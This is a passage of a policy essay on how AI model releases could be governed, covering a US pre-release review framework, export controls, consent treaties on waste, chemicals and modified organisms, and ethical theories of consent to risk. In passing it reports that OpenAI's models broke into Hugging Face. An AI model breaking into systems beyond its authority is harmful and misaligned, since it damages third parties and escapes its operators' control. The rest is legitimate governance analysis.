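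Companies that wanted to comply were working partly from memory, because the White House did not let those at the meeting take the text home or photograph it, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September. One source summarised the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies that they would know when they were making one. The final text had no procedure for reporting incidents to the public, although OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

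The framework leaves out open-weight models and says that nothing in it restricts them after their release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies the framework might include these models later. For now, the government reviews only models that it could still have switched off after launch, which excludes the ones nobody can recall.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have no reason to volunteer for an American review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework was never going to be the right tool for them. The administration has considered other measures, such as making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. These measures could limit the models' use in the United States, but an attacker in country B could still download the weights.

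Since then the administration has relied more on companies' promises. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord, in which the companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal safety teams and submit to outside audits. Trump described the approach as self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials met the companies again on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

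### Is it a licensing system?

The White House can point out that it disclaimed any licensing requirement in its order and that a developer breaks no law by skipping the review. It also has a good security reason to look at these models early, because a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software could do great damage in its first days, before defenders fix them. Congress has passed no law for such cases, and writing a new regulation takes months, whereas Lutnick's letter took effect immediately.

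Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The left-leaning think tank notes that Commerce shut down Anthropic's models, OpenAI then limited its launch at the government's request, and the administration later announced that OpenAI could go ahead. It worries that a president could use such a power to reward friends, for example by giving one political party early access to a model. Semafor reported that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Others suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

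Kessler's own testimony supports the critics. A congressman asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. He answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the process in the executive order. A company that hears this from the head of the agency will reasonably treat the review as compulsory.

Still, a threat is weaker than a licence requirement. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic would have committed a crime by serving foreigners without authorisation. Today, a developer can skip the review and launch lawfully, though the government may later send it a letter. The government would then have to defend a legal theory that courts may reject, which gives a determined company some room to refuse.

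Many of the critics accept that the government should examine powerful models. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, calls review before release reasonable in principle. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), she objects that developers do not know what triggers a review, what happens when the 30 days run out or how to contest a decision. She wants a model to go ahead by default after 30 days unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. She answers the argument for secrecy by pointing out that the government has long published technical limits in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

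Anthropic, too, said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. The Center for American Progress would have Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. So the dispute is mainly about who should create the power and what limits it should have. Defenders of the June order can fairly say that no such law existed when the administration needed one. That is a weaker excuse for keeping the August framework secret, because the administration had two months to write it.

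### What other countries get from it

Export control protects the home state's interests. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He did not have to consider whether hospitals in country C needed the model or whether it was safe for them.

C can still benefit from A's decision, because if A cuts off foreigners, an attacker in B loses the model. But C's hospitals lose it too, as the EU's cybersecurity agency did in June. An American attacker would have kept access to Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners, because the order depended on users' nationality, not their intent. If A allows exports, C receives no notice and has no right to object, however good its evidence.

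It is unclear whether any foreign government can become a "trusted partner" with early access under the August framework. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

Other countries can use export controls of their own. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides whether ASML may export them. The government could demand a say over American models in return for approving exports. But withholding machines would reduce the supply of chips only in later years, so it would not stop the release of a model due next month. In practice, the Netherlands tightened its controls on sales to China after pressure from Washington, so its veto has mostly served American policy.

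Governments also coordinate through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on common lists of arms and dual-use technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the models covered by Trump's order to the technologies on those lists. Adding AI models to the lists would encourage members to control the same models. But China is not a member, and each government would still decide on its own licences, so Country C could join and still be unable to stop a sale from A to B.

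The June shutdown affected Americans as much as foreigners, which gave the government a strong reason to end it quickly. A future shutdown may not affect Americans. HSF Kramer noted that, while the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect information on users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can check this information reliably, it can obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and few American customers will press for the model's return.

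## Treaties that give other states a right to consent

Three environmental treaties can require an exporter of hazardous waste, certain chemicals or genetically modified organisms to get the importing country's agreement before shipping them. Country B can already forbid sales of the hacking model under its own law. A treaty of this kind would also require country A to stop the company from selling the model there if B refused.

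### Hazardous waste

The Basel Convention of 1989 followed scandals in which companies from rich countries dumped toxic waste in poor ones. Suppose a company in Nigeria wants to send used lead batteries to a recycler in Spain, on a ship that stops in Senegal. Nigeria must notify Spain and Senegal in writing, or make the company do so, according to the treaty text in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*. The notice must state the shipment's possible effects on health and the environment.

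Nigeria cannot let the batteries leave until Spain has agreed in writing and confirmed that the recycler has a contract to treat them safely. Senegal can also block the shipment because the waste passes through its territory, though it can waive this right in advance. If the company regularly ships the same kind of waste by the same route, one consent can cover up to 12 months of shipments.

Shipping waste without consent, or with consent obtained by fraud, is illegal traffic, which the parties have agreed to treat as a crime. If the exporter is at fault, its government must normally ensure that the waste is returned within 30 days of learning about the illegal traffic.

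Many governments came to think that consent was not enough, because a poor country might agree for the money or be unable to check what it was accepting. An amendment in force since December 2019 bars the rich countries that have ratified it from sending hazardous waste to poorer ones, even if the importing government consents.

### Listed chemicals

Under the Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, each country makes a standing decision on a chemical instead of deciding on each shipment. The process starts when at least two countries in different regions have banned or severely restricted the chemical and reported this (Secretariat of the Rotterdam Convention, 2020). A committee of government experts reviews the evidence, and the parties must then agree by consensus to list the chemical. A single developing country can also propose a hazardous pesticide that is causing problems under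 local conditions.

Once the parties have listed a chemical, each government has nine months to accept imports, refuse them or set conditions. Thailand, for example, requires importers of the pesticide fenthion to register it and get a licence, according to the Thai news site MGR Online (2026). Exporting countries have six months after these decisions are circulated to make their companies comply. A government that refuses a chemical must ban imports of it from every country and production for its own market, so it cannot use the treaty to protect a domestic manufacturer.

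A country that bans a chemical at home but still exports it must notify each importing country before the first shipment and once a year after that. The exporter has to wait for an answer only if the chemical is on the list.

Adding a chemical to the list takes a long time. Brazil banned the insecticide methyl parathion in December 2015. The expert committee adopted its guidance on the chemical in September 2026, and the parties will decide on the listing in April 2027 at the earliest, according to Down To Earth's *Global chemical review committee adopts guidance on insecticide methyl parathion* (2026). Governments that reported their bans late may have caused some of the delay. The committee also has a queue, with up to 22 notifications on eight other chemicals to review at its September meeting.

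A single government can keep even a recommended chemical off the list, because listing requires consensus. The best-known case is chrysotile, the form of asbestos that companies still sell in large quantities. It causes cancer, and the five other forms are already listed. Listing it would leave the trade legal and only require exporting countries to respect each importer's decision. But the parties have failed to agree on it at every regular conference since 2006, most recently in 2025. Canada, then an exporter, was among the countries that objected early on, and large producers such as Russia and Kazakhstan have objected since. The parties can next consider it in April 2027, when they meet in Panama City.

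In 2023 Switzerland, Australia and other countries proposed a second list, to which the parties could add chemicals by a vote when they couldn't reach consensus. The proposal needed three-quarters of the votes cast and fell short. Importing countries can still ban chrysotile, and dozens have, but no treaty requires exporting countries to enforce those bans.

### Modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 comes closest to a rule about deploying a new technology. It covers living organisms modified with modern biotechnology, and no conference has to list them first. If a Brazilian company wants to sell modified maize seed to farmers in Zambia, Brazil or the company must notify Zambia's authority before the first shipment for planting and describe the organism and its risks (Centre for International Law, *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*,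 2000).

Zambia must base its decision on a risk assessment, but it can make the company carry out the assessment and pay for it. It may refuse even if the science is uncertain. It can change its decision at any time in response to new scientific information, but must give its reasons within 30 days. The company can ask for a new decision when the evidence changes, and Zambia has 90 days to reply.

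The company may keep some information confidential, but not the general description of the organism, the summary of the risk assessment or the emergency plans. Country B would want a similar rule for a frontier model.

The consent procedure exempts organisms that stay inside a controlled facility. It also exempts grain for food, animal feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade in modified crops. For grain, a country that approves a new crop at home has to tell the others within 15 days through a shared database, and each importer then applies its own law.

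### When a government does not answer

A right to consent is of little use to a small ministry if the goods arrive before it has made a decision. The three treaties deal with this differently.

| Treaty | Time to reply | If the government does not reply |
|---|---|---|
| Basel | No fixed limit for the importing country; 60 days for a transit country | The waste may not leave, unless a transit country has waived its right to written consent |
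| Rotterdam | Nine months after the guidance goes out | For one year, exporters need explicit consent, unless the country has registered the chemical or has already used or imported it without banning it |
| Cartagena | 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide | Silence does not count as consent |

When a country doesn't reply, the Rotterdam Convention blocks the export for only one year, starting six months after the secretariat reports the missing reply. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a government can choose a less strict rule for itself by telling the exporter that shipment may go ahead if at least 90 days pass without further word from the government.

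Unanswered requests for consent are a problem under the Basel Convention. At a meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the EU supported measures to deal with countries that do not respond, and the African Group asked for clearer rules on when silence can count as consent, according to Down To Earth's *Basel Convention advances work on e-waste, textiles, hazardous waste* (2026). Treating silence as refusal means an overworked official can block a harmless shipment by accident, while treating it as consent helps exporters most when they ship to countries whose governments are least able to examine requests.

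### Smuggling and missing exporters

The Basel Convention has 191 parties, according to National Law Review's *Basel Convention Parties to Review Options for Addressing Waste Textiles at OEWG-15* (2026). Rotterdam has more than 160 parties and Cartagena more than 170. The United States belongs to none of the three. Canada, Australia and Argentina, which all export modified crops, have not joined Cartagena either.

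A country that hasn't joined a treaty can also challenge restrictions imposed by its members. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO about the EU's slow approval of genetically modified crops, and in 2006 the panel declined to take the Cartagena Protocol into account because the complaining countries had not ratified it. If the main countries where AI developers are based did not join an AI consent treaty, it would give a country that withheld consent little protection against a similar complaint.

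Basel is stricter with outsiders. Its parties may not trade covered waste with a non-party unless they have a separate agreement with equivalent protections. This puts American waste companies at a disadvantage, because they need other countries to take the waste. The same rule would work badly for AI. If B could not buy from companies in a country that had refused to join, B would lose access to models it wants, and the home state would lose one customer.

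Requiring consent has not stopped illegal waste shipments. The *Global E-waste Monitor 2024*, a UN report, estimated that 5.1 million tonnes of discarded electronics crossed borders in 2022, including about 3.3 million tonnes that went from rich countries to poorer ones without proper controls. These figures are rough because illegal shipments go unreported, and nobody knows how much more waste would have moved without the treaty.

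Exporters often evade the rules by mislabelling their goods. In 2013 and 2014 a Canadian company sent the Philippines 103 containers declared as plastic for recycling. Philippine customs officers found household rubbish in them, including used nappies. Canada took back the last 69 containers in 2019, after the Philippines had recalled its ambassador. Many countries now complain that torn and unusable clothing arrives labelled as second-hand clothes, and African governments want consent rules for used textiles as well. An AI company could similarly evade a consent rule by describing early access for customers as research.

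Enforcement between governments has also been slow to develop. The parties to the Rotterdam Convention did not adopt a procedure for dealing with countries that break the rules until 2019, 15 years after the treaty took effect. Still, governments keep asking for these treaties to cover more goods, which suggests that importing countries find it useful to have the right to refuse, even though smugglers ignore it.

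### A supplier that keeps its veto

In the nuclear trade, the supplier's government keeps a veto after delivery. Before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country, that country must normally have a "123 agreement" with the United States, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The buyer then generally needs American consent to enrich the uranium, reprocess the spent fuel or pass the material to another country. Enrichment and reprocessing can both produce material for a bomb. American chip licences also continue to apply after export, but a nuclear buyer has accepted the restrictions in an agreement between governments.

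Buyers accept these terms because they need the technology and can usually run their reactors without doing what the agreement forbids. South Korea operates 26 reactors and has built one of the world's largest civilian nuclear industries under such terms, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why Seoul may not get the Saudi nuclear exception*. South Korea also depends on the United States for its defence, which gives it a reason to avoid an open quarrel over fuel.

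South Korea has nevertheless contested the veto for years. Kim writes in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Uranium Enrichment* (2026) that the South Korean government sought advance consent to enrich uranium or reprocess American spent fuel but could not get it. Japan has had advance consent for reprocessing since 1988. South Korea's current agreement lets it enrich uranium only to below 20 percent and only with written American consent, and reprocessing also needs approval, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026).

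The United States promised in late 2025 to support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Talks opened in June 2026 but have made no progress, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says*. One obstacle is that about seven in ten South Koreans tell pollsters they want their country to have nuclear weapons.

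Saudi Arabia, which has no commercial reactor running, obtained a possible route to uranium enrichment that South Korea had not. Under an agreement signed in July 2026, the American and Saudi governments will study for two years whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes sense. If they decide it does, an American company would build and run the plant. If not, Saudi Arabia may not enrich uranium for ten years, alone or with another country, according to The Korea Times' *US-Saudi nuclear deal offers opportunities, challenges for Korea's own enrichment bid* (2026). WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reports that the agreement will take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress vote to stop it.

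Jun Bong-geun, president of the Korean Nuclear Policy Society, attributes the difference to bargaining power, since Saudi Arabia, unlike South Korea, can credibly threaten to turn to China or Russia. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), which argues against the Saudi agreement, points out that the United Arab Emirates accepted much stricter terms in 2009, permanently giving up enrichment and reprocessing. A supplier's veto is therefore weaker when the buyer can turn to another supplier.

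Country A could use the same arrangement for model weights. It might let a government data centre in B run the hacking model, provided that B asks A before retraining the model, copying the weights or selling access to people in other countries. Inspectors can detect missing nuclear fuel by weighing and counting the stock and checking it against the accounts. They couldn't detect a copied file this way, because the original stays in place, so A would have to control the machines closely or trust B.

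### What would count as a shipment of AI?

The Basel Convention defines a transboundary movement of waste as one from territory under one state's jurisdiction to or through territory under another's. Applying this definition literally to a remote AI service would be absurd, because each answer sent to a user in another country would be a separate import, and every country with a cable along the route could claim the rights of a transit state.

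A treaty could avoid this by defining the event that requires consent. Cartagena's rule applies before an organism's first release in the importing country. An equivalent rule for AI would require B's consent before the company first offers a model to users there, wherever the servers are. A separate rule could cover sending the weights to a data centre in B. Explicitly covering access in the treaty would also avoid a dispute like the one over whether using Fable 5 was an export.

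A consent requirement is harder to apply when a company publishes a model's weights, because the company sends them to no particular country and every country receives them at once. The Cartagena Protocol has a similar gap. If country A releases mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population, the insects may fly into country C regardless of what communities near the release site have agreed to. A must assess the risk first and warn C if it knows that harmful insects are likely to cross the border, but C has no clear right to refuse the release.

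### Who would list a model?

The Rotterdam Convention's method would be far too slow. Two countries would have to ban the model first, experts would have to review the bans, and any home state could then block the listing, as asbestos-producing countries have done with chrysotile. The company would probably have replaced the model long before the process ended.

The Basel Convention offers a faster option than changing its common lists of hazardous wastes. Each country can treat additional wastes as hazardous under its own law and tell the others, which must inform their exporters. A country could do the same for any AI model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test. However, when only the importing country considers a waste hazardous, the duties to notify and wait for consent fall on the importer and the importing state instead of the exporting side. A model offered as a remote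 service may have no importer to carry out these duties, only thousands of customers with accounts.

The Cartagena Protocol describes what needs consent, and exporters have to recognise when their products fit that description. This approach suits AI best because it doesn't require a meeting about each model. But it would be harder to apply to AI than to modified crops, because developers and governments still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities, whereas biologists can readily tell whether a maize plant has been modified.

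### What happens after an update?

Zambia's decision on maize seed can cover later shipments because each batch is the same organism. Consent under the Basel Convention can last 12 months, but only if the waste keeps the same characteristics. A company may change an AI model several times in that period, and requiring consent for every change would either stop ordinary repairs or overwhelm B's officials.

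Consent would have to cover a range of behaviour, as when the FDA approves planned changes to medical software in advance. B could consent to the hacking model and to any later version whose score on the same tests is higher by no more than an agreed margin. The company would have to apply again if it trained a version that exceeded that margin. It should also have to report any change that weakens the safeguards, even if the model's underlying ability has stayed the same.

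### A consent procedure for the hacking model

A treaty between A and B could combine Cartagena's trigger with shorter deadlines. The draft below allows 60 days for a decision, which is the same time Basel gives transit countries and less than a quarter of what Cartagena allows.

| Step | What happens | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | The company's tests show that the model can break into a defended corporate network | The company runs the tests and may not try hard enough to get the model to succeed |
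| 2. Notice | A's regulator sends B the results, the planned safeguards and the launch date | A may classify the results |
| 3. Acknowledgement | B confirms within 10 days that the file is complete | Many governments employ nobody who could tell |
| 4. Decision | B agrees, refuses or sets conditions within 60 days | The company may have a better model by then |
| 5. Silence | The company may not launch in B, unless B has chosen a different rule in advance | A slow ministry keeps its own hospitals from using the model defensively |
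| 6. Enforcement | A penalises the company if it serves B without consent | Some users disguise their location, and A may be reluctant to punish its own company |
| 7. Updates | The company repeats the tests and applies again if the score rises beyond the margin | Customers can add tools that make the model more capable without any update |
| 8. New evidence | B withdraws its consent, and A makes the company cut off access | Attackers may already have what they need |

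Suppose A sends its notice on 1 March. B's experts ask for one more test. On 25 April B agrees, on condition that the company checks its customers' identities and gives B's hospitals access two weeks early. The hospitals repair their systems, and the launch goes well. In June a customer in B who passed the identity check uses the model to attack hospitals in C.

Everyone followed the procedure, and nobody had to ask C.

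### A country that imports nothing

The gap comes from the treaties that the procedure draws on. The Basel Convention defines the "states concerned" as the countries of export, import and transit. That makes some sense for waste, because most of the harm happens where the waste ends up. But Country C neither receives the hacking model nor lies on its route, so it would have no right to refuse, even if the model seriously endangered its hospitals.

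These treaties give countries in C's position some weaker rights. A Basel party that thinks a shipment between other countries may affect its environment can ask that copies of the notification and the reply be sent to the treaty's secretariat. If an accident during transport or disposal is likely to endanger other countries, the parties must make sure those countries hear of it immediately. Under Cartagena, a government that learns of a release likely to send a harmful organism across a border must notify the countries at risk and consult them at once about how to respond.

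Governments could adapt this last rule for AI fairly easily. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, such a rule would have required the United States to warn other countries as soon as it knew. From such a warning, C would learn what the model could do and what to repair. But the rule would not help C before a launch, and it would have to mention misuse explicitly to cover the attack by B's customer.

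If the treaty counted every country at risk as a state concerned, C would have full consent rights, but for a model that anyone can misuse over the internet, so would nearly every other country. Launching would then need almost 200 approvals, and one government could stop it for reasons unrelated to safety, much as a few producers have kept chrysotile off the Rotterdam list. The home states of the leading developers would be unlikely to sign. If the treaty instead gave C the right to see the file and get early access for its hospitals, this would add little to the company's delay and would guarantee C some of what customary law may only entitle it to discuss.

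C might also persuade B to attach conditions that protect outsiders, such as a ban on selling to anyone with a record of computer crime. B has little reason to do this for C's sake alone, but it might agree if C promised to attach the same conditions to models it approves.

The nuclear agreements show another way to protect a country that isn't a buyer. When the United States refuses to let a buyer enrich uranium, the buyer's neighbours are safer, even though they haven't signed the agreement or been consulted. A could likewise protect C by forbidding B to pass the hacking model on. But the protection would last only as long as A wanted it to, and C would have no say, just as Saudi Arabia's neighbours had no vote on whether the United States should leave room for enrichment there.

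## Consent from the people affected

A treaty could give country C a veto over the hacking model without giving its hospital patients a say. C's government might agree to the launch in return for a new data centre, while the patients bore the risk. Governments also refuse things that local people have accepted. In Burkina Faso in 2025, villagers agreed to a release of modified mosquitoes, and the national government then shut the project down. A government's consent shows what its people want only if they can influence the government. Even then, a majority may accept a danger that falls mostly on a minority.

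### Who has a claim to take part

According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate it with a novel in which a Texan billionaire shoots sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but people outside the United States have no democratic way to influence the project. C's patients have much the same lack of influence over the company in country A.

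Under a narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, only people who must obey the government making the decision get a say. This would include A's citizens but exclude C's patients, who may have more to lose.

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the broader principle must include everyone whom any possible outcome of a decision could affect, because often nobody can tell whom a decision affects until someone has made it. If A allows the hacking model, the decision affects patients whose hospitals are attacked. If A forbids it, the decision affects patients whose hospitals would have used the model to find their own flaws. Both groups therefore have a stake in what A decides. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) quotes Goodin as writing that, in principle, we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in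 ...".

Goodin admitted that giving all of humanity a vote was impractical and suggested looking for the closest workable arrangement. Lagerspetz replies that we cannot work out from the principle which arrangement is closest. If all of humanity cannot vote, it does not follow that a nation or a town should decide instead. Goodin also expected voters with nothing at stake to vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz objects that real voters have prejudices and mistaken ideas of their interests, so a million unaffected voters could outvote the thousand people whom the decision affects.

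These objections are weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Nearly everyone would have something at stake, so giving them all a vote no longer looks absurd, though it would be very hard to organise. But the principle supports a share in the decision, not a veto. If patients who fear the model had a veto, the patients who need it would have no say. Fung and Gray also count weaker kinds of influence, such as a right to speak or a requirement that decision-makers review how their choice affects others. A could offer both to people in C without holding a world election.

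### Imposing a risk on someone

Suppose a man loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and she never finds out. Most people would say he wronged her, although she lost nothing. By the same reasoning, the company wrongs C's patients if it exposes them to a serious danger without their agreement, even if no attack ever comes. Someone could answer that the man was reckless but his neighbour has no complaint of her own unless he hurts her. On that view, though, the patients could object only after an attack.

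In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) starts from a right not to be exposed to risks by other people, but he thinks other considerations must sometimes override it. Otherwise, he explains, you could veto my driving in your town, I could veto your coal fire, and everyone would block everyone else. This is the strongest objection to asking for each person's consent. It also applies to AI, because almost any useful program could help a criminal somewhere. Philosophers have proposed several ways around it.

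A regulator could ignore risks below a fixed threshold. Hansson reports that most proposals set a negligible risk of death at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The philosopher Robert Nozick found such limits hard to reconcile with a belief in rights, because someone who steals even a pin violates the owner's rights. Still, thresholds work reasonably well for a factory's emissions, where the risks to different people are mostly separate and experts can estimate them.

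Now suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Each person's risk is at the limit, so the launch might pass. With about 8 billion people in the world, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

The model would kill either nobody or everybody, and humanity could not recover from the second outcome. A limit on individual risk does not distinguish this from a chemical that kills 8,000 people scattered around the world. The risk estimate would also be hard to check. Hansson points out that even sensitive health studies can miss a 1-in-100 increase in a person's lifetime risk of death, and researchers cannot test an estimate of extinction risk through repeated trials. For a layperson, most of the risk may come from the chance that the experts are wrong.

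Compensation works for losses that money can repair, such as damaged computers or cancelled operations. Compulsory insurance could ensure that the money was available, and a company could even pay people in advance for bearing the risk, though a payment they could not refuse would not amount to permission. But nobody can compensate the dead, and a large enough catastrophe would also destroy the insurers and the courts.

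Hansson's own solution is a fair exchange of risks. He rejects allowing any risk whose total benefits outweigh it, because one person's profit could then justify another's danger. But requiring each risk to benefit everyone exposed to it would rule out traffic, because a stranger's driving does nothing for me. He therefore lets people trade risks. I accept the risk from your driving because you accept the risk from mine, and we may each live near a factory whose products the other uses. He adds that the whole system must be fair and must benefit each person exposed, so that a privileged class can't leave the dangerous work to everyone else.

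This reply is the most useful one for the hacking model because it suggests what C's patients could reasonably ask for. If their hospitals get early access and the patients have some influence over the safeguards, they at least get something in return for the risk. If C has no developer of its own and its hospitals cannot afford the model, the patients get little in return.

An exchange of risks is harder to arrange when a danger threatens everyone at once, because the losses could not be evened out later. People also stand to gain different things. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure could sensibly accept a gamble that a healthy twenty-year-old would refuse, but a single deployment imposes it on both.

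Another approach is to work out what people would agree to under fair conditions. A doctor treats an unconscious patient because nearly any patient would want it. This works when everyone would give the same answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two views of what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest expected benefit. If a model offers enormous benefits and a small chance of disaster, Harsanyi's rule might allow its deployment while Rawls's would favour refusing it, so a developer could justify a launch by choosing whichever rule permits it.

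That leaves representation, where someone decides on behalf of a group. It works best when the members can choose their representative and dismiss a bad one. An elected government in C can speak for C's patients in this way, but A's government cannot. Human extinction would also prevent future generations from ever living. As Lagerspetz notes, no one can represent them in the same sense, because people who do not exist yet cannot authorise a representative.

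A representative who follows the majority may also sacrifice a minority. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent, proposes that society withhold consent from an option if too few people accept it, if it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or if a clearly better option exists. These conditions are stricter than a simple majority but less strict than giving each person a veto. For example, people could refuse publication of the hacking model's weights if controlled access gave hospitals most of the same benefits.

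### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have the best-developed claim to be asked for their consent. The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2007, calls on states to consult indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. "Free" means without pressure, "prior" means before the decision, and "informed" means the people know what the project involves and what could go wrong.

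Governments and indigenous organisations disagree about what happens if indigenous peoples refuse consent. The words "in order to obtain" can mean that a state must sincerely try to get consent but may go ahead without it. The United States took this view when it endorsed the Declaration in 2010. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous peoples' rights, wrote in 2009 that the Declaration gives no general veto, though he thought a serious direct impact on indigenous peoples creates a strong presumption that a project should not proceed without their consent.

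A right to consent means little if a government can ignore a refusal. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of indigenous opposition to geoengineering, reports that consultation often amounts to telling people what others have already decided. It adds that indigenous peoples have learned to object early, before anyone has spent much money.

Parts of the Declaration are firmer, saying that no one may relocate indigenous peoples without their consent and that states must prevent hazardous materials from being stored on their lands without it. In 2007, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Suriname had to obtain the Saramaka people's consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory. The consent requirement therefore comes close to a veto over the most serious intrusions, but for others it is mostly a duty to negotiate. The Declaration is not binding, although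 some countries, such as the Philippines, have put the requirement into national law.

A community could use these rules to oppose a data centre on its land. The rules fit the hacking model poorly, because most of C's patients are not indigenous and the danger is unrelated to their territory.

### Village consent for modified mosquitoes

In November 2018 the parties to the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity extended the idea to gene drives. They called on governments to consider releasing organisms carrying them, even for experiments, only after a risk assessment and with measures to limit harm. Where appropriate, the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect should also have been "sought or obtained". A government could follow this wording by asking for consent, even if it was refused. The decision also does not specify how far away a community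 can be and still count as affected, which matters for an insect whose genes could spread across a continent.

Target Malaria, a research project that hopes to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012. In July 2025 the country's biosafety and environmental agencies approved a small release of genetically modified male mosquitoes that carried no gene drive, and an ethics committee agreed. The villages at the field sites had also agreed, according to Target Malaria (2025). They had to decide collectively because nobody can keep released mosquitoes away from a household that refuses.

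On 11 August 2025, researchers trying to fight malaria in Burkina Faso released about 16,000 male mosquitoes, designed to have almost only male offspring, in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt, 2025). A week later the authorities told the team to stop. On 22 August the research ministry ended the whole project, and it planned to destroy the remaining samples (APA News, 2025).

The project had treated the villagers as the people affected. A national coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly opposed the release, and its supporters could reasonably argue that a step towards gene drives concerned the whole country. But a military-led government made the decision to stop, so it is hard to treat that decision as the consent or refusal of Burkina Faso's people. People who might have been spared malaria also had an interest in the decision.

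### The balloon that did not fly

Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, where the indigenous Sámi people live. The flight would have tested equipment for SCoPEx, an experiment on how particles behave in the stratosphere, intended to help researchers understand solar geoengineering. It would not have released any particles. The researchers and their advisory committee had planned to ask for the public's views only once the particle tests began, according to *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*.

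The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in four countries, heard about the flight that February from campaigners against geoengineering. In an open letter, it demanded that the flight be cancelled, warned of catastrophic risks from the technology and complained that nobody had consulted the Sámi or Swedish society at large (Saami Council, *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*). It also said that research of this kind should wait for a full global consensus.

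At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight. AFP (2021) reported that Harvard's advisory committee had also asked for a delay so that it could hear from people in Sweden first. The researchers never flew the balloon. Shaw and Stock report in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the researchers had suspended the project by August 2023 and that its lead scientist later gave it up.

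The Saami Council had no legal power to stop the flight, but it succeeded because the Swedish Space Corporation and Harvard did not want to go ahead over its objection. The Sámi had a special claim to be consulted about a launch from their homeland. The Council also objected to the danger of dimming the sun, but that danger concerned everyone, so the Sámi had no special claim there. A test balloon could hardly have hurt anyone, so the Council was objecting to where the research might lead. Objecting this early makes sense if later stages are harder to stop, though it can also prevent scientists from finding out how dangerous a technology is.

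Researchers who ask a community first can get its consent. *Dimming the midnight sun?* describes a cloud-brightening experiment at Australia's Great Barrier Reef that went ahead with the consent of the local Manduburra organisation, which sent an observer. In Canada, one of two Haida band councils approved an experiment that put iron into the ocean, but many Haida rejected it and said that the council did not speak for them. A developer therefore has to know who can give a community's consent before asking for it.

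### What the public has said about AI

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there was "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter.

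The statement makes refusal the default, as the Cartagena Protocol does when a government does not answer. Supporters can argue that this default is right when nobody could undo a mistake, because people who wait can still change their minds. Opponents can answer that sick people who need new treatments never agreed to wait. The statement also does not define "strong" buy-in, so it is unclear whether 60 percent would be enough, or whether Americans could give it on behalf of everyone else. The signatures cannot settle these questions because the signatories were self-selected.

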